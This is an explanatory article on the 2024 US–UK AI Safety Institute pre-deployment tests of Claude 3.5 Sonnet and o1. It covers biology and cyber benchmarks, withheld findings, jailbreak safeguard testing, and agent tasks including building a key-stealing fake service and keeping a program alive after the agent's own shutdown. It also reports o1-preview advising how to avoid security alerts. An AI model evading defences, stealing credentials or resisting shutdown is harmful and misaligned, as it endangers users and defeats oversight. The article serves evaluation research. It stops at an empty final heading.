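# What joint government tests of frontier AI models left out or withheld, and why

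## What were the joint tests, and what does it mean to avoid a sensitive domain?

In late 2024, two government bodies, the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) and the UK AI Safety Institute (UK AISI), tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before their release. Both were frontier models, a term for the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. The institutes published a 47-page technical report on Claude, *US AISI and UK AISI Joint Pre-Deployment Test*. A second report with the same title (2024) covers o1 in 34 pages. That autumn, a larger group, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (the Network), began its own joint exercises, mostly on language, fraud and data leakage.

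Both reports on the US–UK tests have a section on biology and one on cyber operations, meaning the skills of breaking into computer systems. The common account that governments avoided dangerous subjects and redacted what they did publish is therefore mostly wrong for these tests. UK AISI tested the models in biology but withheld its findings, while US AISI published biology results from a public set of questions about laboratory research. Saying that a government "avoided" a subject therefore doesn't make clear whether anyone tested it, what kind of task they used, or how much they published.

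### What an evaluation measures

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do when someone makes a fair effort to get good work out of it. A safeguard evaluation tests whether the model refuses harmful requests, even when the user tries a "jailbreak", a prompt written to get round the refusal. *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a summary for general readers by the US and UK AI Safety Institutes, lists four techniques. The institutes asked the model questions and graded the answers, usually with the help of another model. They set it tasks to carry out as an agent. A scientific expert watched it work, and machine learning experts tried to jailbreak it.

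Most of the cyber results come from agent tasks, which run as a loop. The evaluator's software sends the model a text with the task, the available tools and a record of everything so far. The model replies with a command. The software runs it on a sealed-off virtual computer, adds the output to the record and sends the updated text back to the model. This repeats until the model succeeds or reaches the step limit, which was 100 messages in the US cyber tests.

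For many of these tasks the institutes report Pass@10, the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in ten attempts. This measure accounts for users who can easily check whether an attempt worked, as hackers often can, and try again if it failed. Pass@10 can be much higher than the success rate per attempt. A model with a one-in-ten chance at each of ten independent attempts has a chance of 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent, of succeeding at least once. In practice the difference may be small. On the 40 US cyber tasks, Claude succeeded in 26.5 per cent of all attempts and had a Pass@10 of 32.5 per cent, because it solved eight tasks every time and 27 never.

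A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Anyone can download a public benchmark and repeat the test, but the questions and answers may also end up in a model's training data, which inflates its score. Evaluators call this contamination. Keeping the tasks private reduces the problem but makes the result hard for outsiders to check.

None of these scores measures uplift, the extra ability a person gains from a model compared with other available help. To measure it, researchers need to compare how people do a realistic task with and without the model. A high score on biology questions is a reason to run such a study, but a poor substitute for it. Both institutes list uplift studies as future work.

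In a pre-deployment evaluation, outsiders test a model before its developer releases it to the public, which gives the developer a chance to act on the findings. But the testers have access for only a short time, and the model may still change. The version of o1 that the institutes tested lacked some of the safety measures planned for the public version, and it had trouble using tools, which the testers had to work around. In both reports, the institutes warn readers not to treat the results as evidence that a model is or isn't fit for release.

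### Why biology and cyber are sensitive and language is not

Biology and cyber are sensitive because the same skills can be used for good or harm. In biology, the institutes give the example of work with pathogens, where a model's help could lead to a life-saving treatment or a weapon. In cyber, a model that finds software flaws can help a company fix them or a criminal exploit them. Chemistry and nuclear science raise the same problem, and policy writing often groups chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards together as CBRN.

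Testing such skills creates material that is awkward to publish. A hard question about making a pathogen more dangerous, printed with its answer key, is a small piece of weapons knowledge. A set of such questions also reveals some of what a government knows and worries about. Detailed scores could help an attacker choose a model and learn which steps to trust it with. Publishing is less risky for a test of whether a chatbot answers a question about bus timetables as well in Swahili as in English. If the evaluator publishes every question, the worst likely outcome is that later models train on them, which is known as contamination.

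A test's subject does not fully determine whether it is sensitive, though. The biology questions that US AISI used were already on the internet, so an institute could reprint them without telling a would-be attacker anything new. Safeguard tests can be sensitive whatever the subject, because an attacker could use a working jailbreak.

### The institutes and their agreement

Both governments announced their institutes in November 2023, the month of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. US AISI was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a standards and measurement body within the Commerce Department. UK AISI was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.

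On 1 April 2024 the US Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, and the UK Technology Secretary, Michelle Donelan, signed a memorandum of understanding between the two countries' AI safety institutes. According to *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), the UK government's note on the memorandum's key elements, the institutes intended to develop a shared approach to evaluations, covering methods, infrastructure and processes. They also intended to collaborate on technical research, look into exchanging staff, and carry out at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model. The US Department of Commerce made the same commitment to a joint test in its announcement, and Donelan repeated it in a written statement to the UK Parliament (2024) on 16 April.

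Both of the institutes' published joint tests dealt with models that the public could not yet use, which went further than the institutes had promised. But they had agreed to share information "in accordance with national laws and regulations, and contracts", so they did not promise to show each other everything. The UK government's note also does not commit either side to publishing results.

Anthropic released the upgraded Claude on 22 October 2024, and the institutes published their report four weeks later, on 19 November. The Network held its first meeting the next day. OpenAI released o1 on 5 December, and the second joint report followed 13 days later, on 18 December. "Pre-deployment" therefore refers to when the testing took place, since the public could read the findings only after the models were released.

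All three bodies have since changed their names. UK AISI became the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and kept its initials. US AISI became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) later that year. Stanciuc (2026), in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*, still introduces it as "the renamed US AI Safety Institute". The Network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025.

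The US body has changed its name again. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced an order of 29 September that replaced the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". Two weeks later, Reuters's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) called the body the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. An Associated Press story that PBS News ran as *AP sources* (2026) says its staff report informally to a White House office. ABC News ran the same story as *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), and its summary adds that the body, which was more open when the two 2024 reports came out, has stopped publishing its research.

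### What "joint" meant

In the joint tests, each institute ran its own set, which the institutes describe as "separate but complementary tests". They discussed methods and how to interpret the results, and both gave their initial findings to the developer before the release.

The cyber tests show this arrangement most clearly. US AISI gave the models 40 public challenges, while UK AISI gave them 47, of which 15 were public and 32 were private. The reports present the two sets of results one after the other, without combining them into a single score. The institutes also did not need to agree on what to publish, so one could publish its biology results while the other withheld its own.

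For the safeguard tests on Claude, US AISI used a jailbreak that UK AISI had written against an earlier version of the model. UK AISI shared the prompt with US AISI, but neither institute published it. It is unclear whether UK AISI also shared the biology findings, because the institutes mention only that they worked together on interpretation.

Other parties also saw the work. The US AI Safety Institute and UK AI Safety Institute's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* credits experts from four other US agencies, including the National Security Agency, with helping on the American side. In its system card for o1, the safety document published with the model, OpenAI confirms that both institutes tested a version before release but leaves out their results.

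### Four things that can happen to a sensitive test

Suppose that an institute wants to know whether a new model could help someone to make a nerve agent. The examples below are invented.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Not tested | No test in that area formed part of the exercise, as far as the public record shows | The institute tests translation and fraud, and runs nothing in chemistry |
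| Tested by proxy | A harmless, usually public, task stands in for the dangerous ability | The model answers exam questions about purifying a common dye |
| Tested but not published | The institute reports work in the area and states that it is not releasing its findings | Chemists write secret questions about nerve agents; the report mentions the work and gives no scores |
| Published in full | Readers get the method, the tasks and the results | The institute posts every dye question online with the model's answers and scores |

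The dye questions appear twice because a test can use a proxy task and still have its results published in full. US AISI's biology work comes close to doing both. A government may therefore publish a great deal about its tests but little about the danger itself.

"Not tested" is the hardest of the four to establish, since an institute can run a test and never mention it. For instance, the o1 report has no safeguard section, although the Claude report has a long one. The institutes do not explain why, but a plausible reason is that the version of o1 they tested did not yet have all its safety measures. Neither report contains a test of ability in chemical weapons or nuclear science. Some requests in the Claude safeguard tests concerned chemical weapons, but those tests measured whether the model would comply, and UK AISI did not check whether its answers were accurate.

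Redaction means blacking out parts of a finished document, so readers can still see where the removed text was and roughly how long it was. Neither report has redaction marks or visible gaps. In both, UK AISI covers its biology findings with the same single sentence, saying it is "not publishing its findings in this domain at this time". Readers cannot tell from that how much material was left out.

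Elsewhere the institutes publish results but withhold some details of the tests. They give jailbreaks labels such as "Known Attack #1" and report their success rates but not their wording, and UK AISI describes only some of its cyber tasks. This is selective disclosure, in which the evaluator publishes a test's purpose, method and main results but withholds details that would be dangerous to release or would spoil the test for future use.

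Withholding results is different from not running a test. UK AISI has biology findings and jailbreak wording that it could release. US AISI states that its biology evaluations covered practical research tasks and did not cover knowledge of biological weapons. On the public record, it never ran that test, so it would have no results on weapons knowledge to release.

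## What did the US–UK reports publish about biology?

All the biology results in the two joint reports come from US AISI, because UK AISI withheld its own. US AISI gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 multiple-choice questions about laboratory research, from a set that anyone can download.

### What the UK's sentence establishes

In the biology sections of the Claude and o1 reports, the US AI Safety Institute and UK AI Safety Institute (UK AISI) state that they both assessed how well the model could help with practical biological research. In both reports, they add that UK AISI is not publishing its findings "at this time".

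The institutes don't describe the UK tests or give a reason for withholding the results. The findings were not necessarily alarming, since an institute may also hold back reassuring results, for instance to protect its questions. UK AISI used the same words for two models from different companies, a month apart. This suggests a general policy on biology rather than a reaction to one model's score, though neither institute confirms it. The institutes also don't say whether the initial findings that each developer received included the UK's biology results.

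The words "at this time" left room for later publication, and UK AISI did publish some biology results in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* (2025) calls the report its first public overview of how the most advanced AI systems are developing. The report pools results from many models and doesn't name them in its biology charts, so readers can't look up the missing scores for Claude or o1. It does show that the best models first beat biologists with PhDs on UK AISI's own open-ended questions at the beginning of 2024, months before the joint tests in which US AISI found Claude and o1 mostly below expert level. The unpublished British results may therefore have differed considerably from the American ones.

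### The questions US AISI used

US AISI used the Language Agent Biology Benchmark (LAB-Bench), whose public version had 1,967 multiple-choice questions in eight categories. US AISI preferred it to tests of textbook knowledge because models already did about as well as experts on many of those, so a slightly higher score would have meant little. LAB-Bench also had a human baseline from PhD-level biologists who answered the same kinds of question.

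The main tests covered five of the eight categories, or 1,166 questions.

| Category | Questions | What they ask for | Python tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeqQA | 600 | Reading and manipulating DNA and protein sequences | Yes |
| CloningScenarios | 33 | Working through a multi-step plan to join pieces of DNA | Yes |
| ProtocolQA | 108 | Finding what went wrong in a laboratory procedure and suggesting a change | No |
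| FigQA | 181 | Interpreting figures from biology papers | No |
| TableQA | 244 | Interpreting tables from biology papers | No |

Questions in the other three categories require information from research papers, their supplementary files and biological databases. US AISI ran these categories only in a side test, which repeated the original LAB-Bench paper's set-up and gave the models no tools. Many questions about supplementary files depended on material the models couldn't see, and the models declined to answer a very large number of them.

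US AISI said that SeqQA, CloningScenarios and ProtocolQA may be particularly relevant to biological risk because work with dangerous organisms relies on the basic skills they test. One such skill is molecular cloning, which means joining pieces of DNA, usually into a small ring called a plasmid, and having bacteria copy the result. Biologists routinely do this for harmless purposes, and someone who wanted to alter a pathogen might need it too.

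The human experts could use software for SeqQA and CloningScenarios, so US AISI gave the models a Python interpreter to write and run short programs. It included packages for handling sequences, simulating cloning and designing primers, the short pieces of DNA that mark out a stretch for copying. Staff read the logs of trial runs and adjusted the set-up where the models kept making the same mistakes.

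The experts could decline a question by choosing "Insufficient Information", but US AISI made the models answer every question. To make the scores comparable, it gave the experts the success rate of a random guess on each question they skipped. For example, if an expert answered 80 of 100 four-option questions and got 60 right, the 20 skipped questions would add 20 × ¼ = 5, for a score of 65 per cent. This method may slightly understate how well the experts would have done if forced to guess, since they could often have ruled out an option or two.

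US AISI also tried the original rules, which let models decline to answer questions, as the experts could. The models generally answered fewer questions than the experts and got a smaller share of their answers right.

### How Claude and o1 scored

With the Python tools, Claude did slightly better than the experts on SeqQA, about as well on TableQA, and significantly worse on CloningScenarios, ProtocolQA and FigQA. Without the tools, it scored well below the experts on SeqQA. The tools made no clear difference on CloningScenarios.

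Biology specialists at the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped the US AI Safety Institute test o1, according to its joint summary with the UK AI Safety Institute. The results were similar. o1 matched the experts on TableQA and did worse than them in the other four categories, although its SeqQA score with tools was close to the experts' score.

On CloningScenarios, US AISI also tried a majority vote, running o1 twenty times on each question and taking the most frequent answer. Scored this way, o1 with tools matched the experts. Voting helps when a model picks the right answer more often than any other, but not reliably. If it picks the right option 40 per cent of the time and each of three wrong ones 20 per cent of the time, a single attempt usually fails, but the vote usually succeeds. Unlike Pass@10, a majority vote is useful even to someone who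 cannot check the answer, because it needs only the model's own replies. US AISI did not try it on SeqQA because running 600 questions twenty times each would have cost too much.

The CloningScenarios comparison uses only 33 questions, so each is worth three percentage points. If a model gets about half of them right, the standard error, or how far the score might shift with a different sample of questions, is nearly nine points, compared with about two for the 600 SeqQA questions. The SeqQA scores are therefore fairly precise, but the finding that a model "matched the experts" on cloning is only approximate.

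Multiple choice may also overstate the ability of a model that can eliminate wrong options without knowing how to find the right one. To check this on o1 and its comparison models, US AISI rewrote five types of SeqQA question, 40 of each, so that the models had to supply the answer themselves. It chose types with a single unambiguous answer, such as the length of a copied piece of DNA. Most models, including o1, scored lower without the options. The exception was the task of predicting how many fragments an enzyme will cut a piece of DNA into. US AISI's explanation is that a model either finds the cutting sites or doesn't, so a list of possible totals helps little.

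Many of o1's wrong answers were nearly right. In one case the correct fragment lengths were 49, 876 and 75 letters, and o1 answered 50, 876 and 74. It had found both cuts but placed each one letter too far along. In another, it gave a length of 380 instead of 379. Given a list of options, a model that calculates 380 can choose 379. Some of the drop in scores therefore reflects stricter marking, not just the loss of lucky elimination.

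### What has changed since 2024

These scores describe models from late 2024, and newer models have overtaken them. *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) reports that models have come close to full marks or passed human level on parts of the original LAB-Bench. Models have now passed the experts on CloningScenarios, where Claude had been far behind, though the paper, several of whose authors built LAB-Bench, repeats their earlier caution about the human baseline in that category. On UK AISI's private open-ended biology questions, the experts scored 38 per cent, and the best models by 2025 scored up to 60 per cent higher than that, or about 61 per cent.

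Laurent and colleagues wrote a harder set of questions because the old ones had become too easy. Models now have to write their own answers, and often have to find the relevant paper or DNA sequence first. The new cloning tasks also ask for a complete plan, including every reagent and step, whereas the old ones asked about a narrow part of a plan. Accuracy fell by 26 to 46 per cent, depending on the model and the type of task.

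Complete laboratory plans remain difficult for AI systems. In *BenchBench-Cloning* (Sivakumar, Ciaccia and colleagues, 2026), eight systems attempted 65 cloning tasks based on laboratory notebooks and published studies. For 50 of the tasks, a simulator carried out each plan step by step and passed it only if it produced exactly the right piece of DNA. The best system, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in 30.6 per cent of attempts across all 65 tasks, and the others ranged from 8.6 to 22.2 per cent. GPT-6 Astra did much better with repeated attempts, solving 36 of the 50 simulated tasks at least once in ten tries.

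Many of the failed plans were mostly correct. One task called for five DNA constructs, including a control needed to rule out a rival explanation of the result. Of the 39 sets the systems submitted, 38 had the other four constructs right, but none included the control. Models in 2026 can therefore beat experts on the kind of question US AISI asked in 2024 and still fail most whole experiments on the first attempt.

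### Why a score leaves weapons uplift uncertain

LAB-Bench is a proxy because it leaves out what US AISI, in the Claude report, calls "unequivocally risky activities." A reader has to make several further assumptions to conclude from a high score that a model would help someone make a weapon.

A model that answers separate questions well may still fail at a long piece of work, because errors add up. If a plan has ten steps and the model gets each one right 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, it will get the whole plan right only about 35 per cent of the time (0.9¹⁰). The cloning results from 2026 fit this pattern.

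The person using the model also matters. The experts who write LAB-Bench questions have already worked out what to ask and included the necessary details. A beginner has to do that alone and may not notice a wrong answer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, had people with little biology experience work on eight sets of biology problems, one of them from LAB-Bench. On the LAB-Bench questions, models alone scored 60.5 per cent and novices using models scored 42.2 per cent, so the novices' answers missed much of what the models could do. A few participants also found LAB-Bench questions posted in full online, a risk with public tests, although the researchers had asked them not to look at the answers.

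Putting a correct answer into practice requires keeping cells alive and uncontaminated, measuring tiny volumes and noticing when a culture looks unhealthy, and multiple-choice questions test none of these skills. Finally, success in ordinary laboratory work would have to carry over to making a weapon, which would also require obtaining a dangerous agent, producing enough of it and finding a way to spread it.

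A low score is also inconclusive, because the testers may have failed to get the model's best work. Claude went from well below the experts to slightly above them on SeqQA once it had a few standard software packages, and o1 caught up on cloning when US AISI counted votes. US AISI expects that better tools, such as web search and access to scientific papers, would raise the scores further.

Another problem is that US AISI compared the models with people who have PhDs. This helps to show whether a model could stand in for an expert, but uplift has to be measured from the user's own starting point, and a beginner's is much lower. Across all their tests, Zhang and colleagues found that access to models raised novices' accuracy from about 5 per cent to more than 17 per cent. A model that is worse than a specialist can still greatly help someone who knows almost nothing. It might also be poor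 at reading figures but good at the one step where a particular person is stuck, and an average score would hide this.

I think the argument about low scores matters more for 2024, because most of the published results were below the expert level and could easily be read as reassuring.

### What laboratory studies would add

Both reports recommend uplift studies for biology, in which people would carry out practical research tasks in a real laboratory with help from a model. US AISI thought these studies would better show how much AI helps with complex procedures. Without such data, and without better test questions, it remained "uncertain" how o1's biological abilities might translate into real-world risk.

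The following summer, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran a large study of this kind, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. One group could use the internet. The other could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which the researchers chose partly for their scores on ProtocolQA and cloning questions. Over eight weeks, participants worked without human guidance on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence.

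The main measure was how many people completed three central tasks: growing cells, cloning DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with access to models did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). The models had been picked for their high benchmark scores, but they did not produce a detectable improvement on this measure. One likely reason is that they often gave participants the wrong sequences and reagents for the cloning task. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

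Hong and colleagues do not conclude that the models were useless. They had expected about 40 per cent of the group with models and 19 per cent of the other group to finish. Because so few people did, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 per cent of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of those without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. People with models also tended to get further through the steps of each task. In an unplanned analysis of all the tasks together, the researchers estimated that models made success about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both a small harmful effect and a substantial benefit.

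UK AISI is more positive about its own internal studies, in which novices with access to a model succeeded at hard laboratory tasks. It hopes to publish more of those results. Skill in using the models may explain some of the difference, since Hong and colleagues gave their participants only four hours of training with them.

Their trial still used a proxy, though a much closer one than LAB-Bench. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain their own materials. They practised the stages separately, with a simplified cloning task, and made a virus that researchers commonly use to carry genes into cells.

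## What did the US–UK reports publish about cyber, software and safeguards?

UK AISI withheld its biology findings, but both institutes published scores for hacking skills. Of the 87 cyber tasks in each report, 55 are public. Experts inside and outside UK AISI wrote the other 32 for its private use, but UK AISI reported how well the models did on them. The institutes were even more open about their software tests.

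### How a Capture the Flag test works

All 87 tasks are Capture the Flag challenges, a format from hacking competitions. The organiser hides a short secret text, called the flag, in a computer system with one or more weaknesses. A competitor must find and exploit a weakness to reach the flag. Marking is easy to automate because a program only needs to compare the competitor's answer with the flag.

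*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a website login that requires a password and a one-time code. Competitors get a copy of the site's files with a dummy flag, while the real flag sits on a separate server. The files reveal the password and a programming mistake in how the site checks codes. A competitor who notices both can log in to the real site and collect the flag. The first human team to solve this task needed 52 minutes. In the US tests, Claude solved it in four of ten attempts.

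The scoring is all or nothing, so a model that finds the password but misses the second mistake gets zero. Zhang, Perry and colleagues split each task into smaller questions to give partial credit, but US AISI reported only whether the models captured the flag. The scores may understate how much a model could help a human who can do the missing step. They may also overstate what a model could do alone, since a real attacker often has to chain many weaknesses and doesn't know in advance that any exist.

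### US AISI's 40 public tasks

US AISI used Cybench, a benchmark that Zhang, Perry and colleagues built at Stanford University. Its 40 tasks come from four professional-level competitions held between 2022 and 2024. They cover cryptography, web security, forensics, reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code), exploiting flaws in compiled programs, and a miscellaneous category. The benchmark rates each task's difficulty by how long the first human team took to solve it, from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes.

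The Stanford researchers published all their code and data, including a script that solves each task. They did so partly because UK AISI and OpenAI had kept similar tests private, so others could not easily run them. Publishing the solutions makes contamination more likely, so the researchers chose recent tasks, nearly half of them released after December 2023.

Claude solved 13 of the 40 tasks, a Pass@10 of 32.5 per cent, and o1 solved 18, or 45 per cent. Neither solved any of the 16 tasks that had taken the first human team more than 75 minutes. Claude solved 14 tasks when US AISI tested it again for the o1 report, so the fairest comparison is 45 per cent with 35 per cent. The standard error on each figure is about eight percentage points, but o1's lead is more convincing than that suggests, because both models attempted the same tasks and o1 solved every task that any of the other models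 solved, plus three in cryptography that none of them did.

The scores also depend on the testers' set-up. Zhang, Perry and colleagues had tested the earlier version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, and without hints it solved nothing that had taken humans more than 11 minutes. In US AISI's tests, the same model solved a 75-minute task in one of ten attempts, probably because US AISI gave it more tries and different tools. Halving the limit of 100 messages would have lowered the upgraded Claude's success rate by less than one percentage point. The o1 model kept solving more tasks as the limit rose, so it might have scored higher with a higher limit.

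These results are now mainly of historical interest. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports a large jump in that model's benchmark scores. According to *Section 3*, an online summary of the card's cyber chapter, the model solved all 35 tasks in a subset of Cybench on every attempt.

### UK AISI's nine domains and seven levels

UK AISI took 15 of its 47 tasks from a public competition called CSAW. Public tasks come with information about how human competitors did, which helps in judging how hard the tasks are. UK AISI used private tasks to represent specific, plausible ways to misuse a model and to reduce the risk of contamination.

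In both reports, UK AISI divides the skills that matter for cyber attacks into nine domains.

| Domain | What it covers | Did UK AISI assess it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Vulnerability discovery | Finding weaknesses | Yes |
| 2. Vulnerability exploitation | Using weaknesses, often by writing scripts | Yes |
| 3. Social engineering | Getting access by manipulating people | No |
| 4. Malicious code | Writing code that hijacks a system or stays hidden in it | Not as a domain, though two tasks involved it |
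| 5. Network operations | Using network technology for an attack | Yes |
| 6. Operating systems | Finding one's way around Linux and Windows | Yes |
| 7. Critical national infrastructure | Knowledge that helps in attacking essential services and their suppliers | No |
| 8. Attack planning | Working out the steps of a complex attack | Yes, but not thoroughly |
| 9. Attack execution | Carrying out a long attack that needs several skills | Yes, but not thoroughly |

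UK AISI also rated the skill each task needs on a scale from 0 to 6. Level 0 means no cybersecurity skill. Level 1 is a technical non-expert, such as a software engineer who knows little about security. Level 2 is an apprentice with one to three years of professional experience, level 3 is a practitioner with three to ten years, and level 4 is an expert with deep knowledge of several domains. Level 5 is a state with moderate resources, and level 6 is a state with ample resources.

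A task can have different ratings in different domains. In one sample task, the model must break out of a restricted part of a computer's file system. This task is rated 2 for exploitation and operating systems but only 1 for network operations. A model that fails it may still have the network skills the task requires, so a model's score in one domain partly depends on its skills in others.

The ratings are also judgements. The people who wrote or adapted each task proposed its rating, and a UK AISI researcher then made the ratings consistent across the set. UK AISI warns that the tasks may not resemble the real work of people at each level. A "non-expert level" task is one that a non-expert should be able to solve, whether or not non-experts attack computers in this way.

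### What the British tasks left out

UK AISI's statements about malicious code seem to conflict. In a note to the list of domains in both reports, it states that it did not assess social engineering, malicious code or critical national infrastructure. Later in the o1 report, it says that "only two tasks" tested malicious code. One of the sample tasks, in which the model must redirect internet users to the wrong address, is also rated level 1 for malicious code.

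Most likely, two tasks needed some skill with malicious code but mainly measured other skills, and UK AISI thought two tasks were too few to assess the domain. It gave no separate score for malicious code in either report. The public record shows no cyber capability test for social engineering or critical national infrastructure.

UK AISI gives practical reasons for some of these gaps. It doubts that automated tests are the best way to measure skills such as social engineering, where a person would work with the model over many exchanges. It recommends uplift studies and expert probing for these skills.

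The tasks also stopped at level 4, leaving out the two nation-state levels. Most were at levels 1 and 2, a few were at level 3, and two were at level 4. In the o1 report, UK AISI explains that automated tests at the nation-state levels are "inherently difficult" to prepare because state attackers are highly sophisticated and have large resources. A single challenge on one virtual computer can hardly represent a team that spends months on a target.

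Secrecy is another possible reason for leaving out nation-state tasks, though neither institute mentions it. A realistic task might reveal what British agencies know about such attacks, but UK AISI could have kept it private, as it did with 32 others. UK AISI also had less need for such tasks in 2024, because Claude and o1 failed nearly all the tasks above apprentice level, and a harder task that every model failed would have added little.

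UK AISI's later work supports the practical explanation. As models improved, UK AISI built harder tests and published the results. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports that the model solved 73 per cent of expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. UK AISI notes that even these challenges test skills in isolation, so it had also built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Attacking the network requires 32 steps, which UK AISI estimates would take a human about 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts.

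That network was small and weakly defended. UK AISI then built harder ones in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber defence agency. In UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the two OpenAI models, with their cyber safeguards switched off, broke into the hardest of these networks in every completed run. Unlike the earlier network, this one had no planted way in.

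### What the British tasks showed

On the British non-expert tasks, Claude had a Pass@10 of 90 per cent and o1 had 79 per cent, although o1 did better on Cybench. The British gap is small, since the Claude tests included only 29 of these tasks and 11 percentage points is about three of them. The three Cybench tasks that only o1 solved were all in cryptography, so a set with a different mix of subjects could easily favour Claude. Trouble with tools may also have lowered o1's score.

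UK AISI also published results by domain. Claude solved 82 per cent of the 17 non-expert exploitation tasks, compared with 59 per cent for its June version. Claude solved 72 per cent of the 18 non-expert network operations tasks. It scored 69 and 75 per cent for attack planning and execution, but UK AISI said it could not draw strong conclusions from these scores because the tests were not designed to cover those domains fully.

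UK AISI also studied how much human help Claude needed. A tester took three tasks that Claude had failed and either added hints to the instructions or corrected its work as it went along. In one task with three weaknesses, Claude consistently found two but could not exploit the third, even with hints. In another, it could not write working code even after the tester gave it the right strategy and part of the program. In the third, it found every device on the network and made a correct plan but could not carry it out.

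These findings are useful because, unlike a percentage, they show where the model got stuck. UK AISI names the tasks and describes each in a sentence or two, but it does not publish the hints or a record of the attempts.

UK AISI did not report such probing for o1 and said it had too little time to find the upper limit of the model's abilities. It did include one result from extra tests of o1-preview, an earlier OpenAI model, which could warn users when a technique might set off security alerts and advise them on how to avoid this. UK AISI thought o1 could probably do the same, since it did better on the automated network tasks. This is among the most sensitive cyber findings in either report because the skill is directly useful to an intruder. UK AISI published it in two sentences, without a score, an example or any description of the test.

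### The review by CISA and the National Security Agency

For o1, US AISI supplemented its automated scores by having experts read transcripts of the models at work. The reviewers were its own cyber specialists and experts from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend American government networks and essential services, and the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers signals intelligence and works on cyber defence.

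In the o1 report, the US AI Safety Institute and UK AI Safety Institute write that these experts judged how hard and realistic the Cybench tasks were, and what the models' strengths and weaknesses might mean for "real-world tasks and workflows of concern". Readers need this kind of judgement to decide whether a 45 per cent score on competition puzzles is worrying.

The report includes almost nothing from the review. US AISI describes the review in one paragraph on its methods, and the results that follow cover success rates, the outcome of each task and the number of messages the models used. US AISI credits none of the findings to the reviewers and does not report whether they agreed with each other or thought the tasks were realistic.

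The reviewers' opinions may have influenced US AISI's suggestions for future work, which include testing whether a model can customise malicious software, move through a network after breaking in, or evade defences. But the earlier Claude report has a very similar list, and the institutes do not credit CISA or the NSA with helping on that model. Readers therefore can't tell what the reviewers added.

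UK AISI said it was withholding its biology findings. US AISI did not say this about the expert opinions, so it is unclear whether it considered them too sensitive or too informal to publish. Readers know that the review took place and which questions it covered, but not how the experts answered them.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) later used a benchmark called ExploitBench to test writing an attack for a known weakness, one of the skills on the institutes' list.

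### Software and AI development

The institutes published the most detail about software and AI development. They tested these skills because a model that speeds up AI research could help people build dangerous systems, even if it isn't dangerous itself. The tasks are mostly ordinary engineering.

US AISI used nine of the 13 tasks in MLAgentBench, a public benchmark in which an agent tries to improve a machine learning model. One task, for instance, is to identify sea creatures in underwater photographs. A score of 0 per cent means no improvement on a simple starting solution, and 100 per cent means matching the best known human result:

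score = (agent's result − starting result) ÷ (best human result − starting result)

If the starting program labels 60 per cent of photographs correctly, the best human program 90 per cent and the agent's program 75 per cent, the agent scores 15 ÷ 30, or 50 per cent. US AISI counted negative scores as zero.

Claude averaged 57 per cent and o1 averaged 48 per cent. But when US AISI retested Claude for the o1 report, Claude averaged 49 per cent, almost the same as o1. The retest allowed ten attempts per task instead of five and 100 messages per attempt instead of 60, but capped the time spent running tools at two hours. The text of the o1 report refers to nine tasks, but the published figures for individual tasks show that its averages cover eight, leaving out one on predicting house prices.

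UK AISI used 14 groups of related tasks, which it calls task families, and adapted just over half of them from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The tasks range from short questions that need web research to removing duplicates from a large dataset, and take human experts between 5 minutes and 20 hours. The institutes call these tests "privately developed" in their summaries for general readers, but the technical reports show that several families come from public sources and others from METR's private collection.

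Claude succeeded in 66 per cent of attempts at software engineering, 5 per cent at machine learning and 47 per cent at general reasoning. For o1 the figures were 50, 2 and 57 per cent. UK AISI also published scores for each family of tasks, so readers can see how each one affects the averages. In the o1 report, part of o1's disadvantage in software engineering comes from a family in which some of the tools are faulty. On that family, o1 succeeded 24 per cent of the time and Claude 72 per cent. Without it, the software engineering averages would be about 54 per cent for o1 and 66 per cent for Claude.

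A few of these tasks are more harmful than the domain's name suggests. In one, the agent builds a fake version of Anthropic's service that steals users' access keys. In another, which appears only in the o1 report, the agent must keep a program working after its own shutdown while an opponent tries to stop it. UK AISI describes both tasks and gives the scores. Claude succeeded at the fake service task in 20 per cent of attempts, according to its own report, and o1 succeeded in 30 per cent. The institutes therefore published some results that involved harmful skills.

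In the Claude report, UK AISI also admits that it ran some tasks fewer times than it had intended, and that it may have counted some technical faults as failures by the model.

### Safeguards

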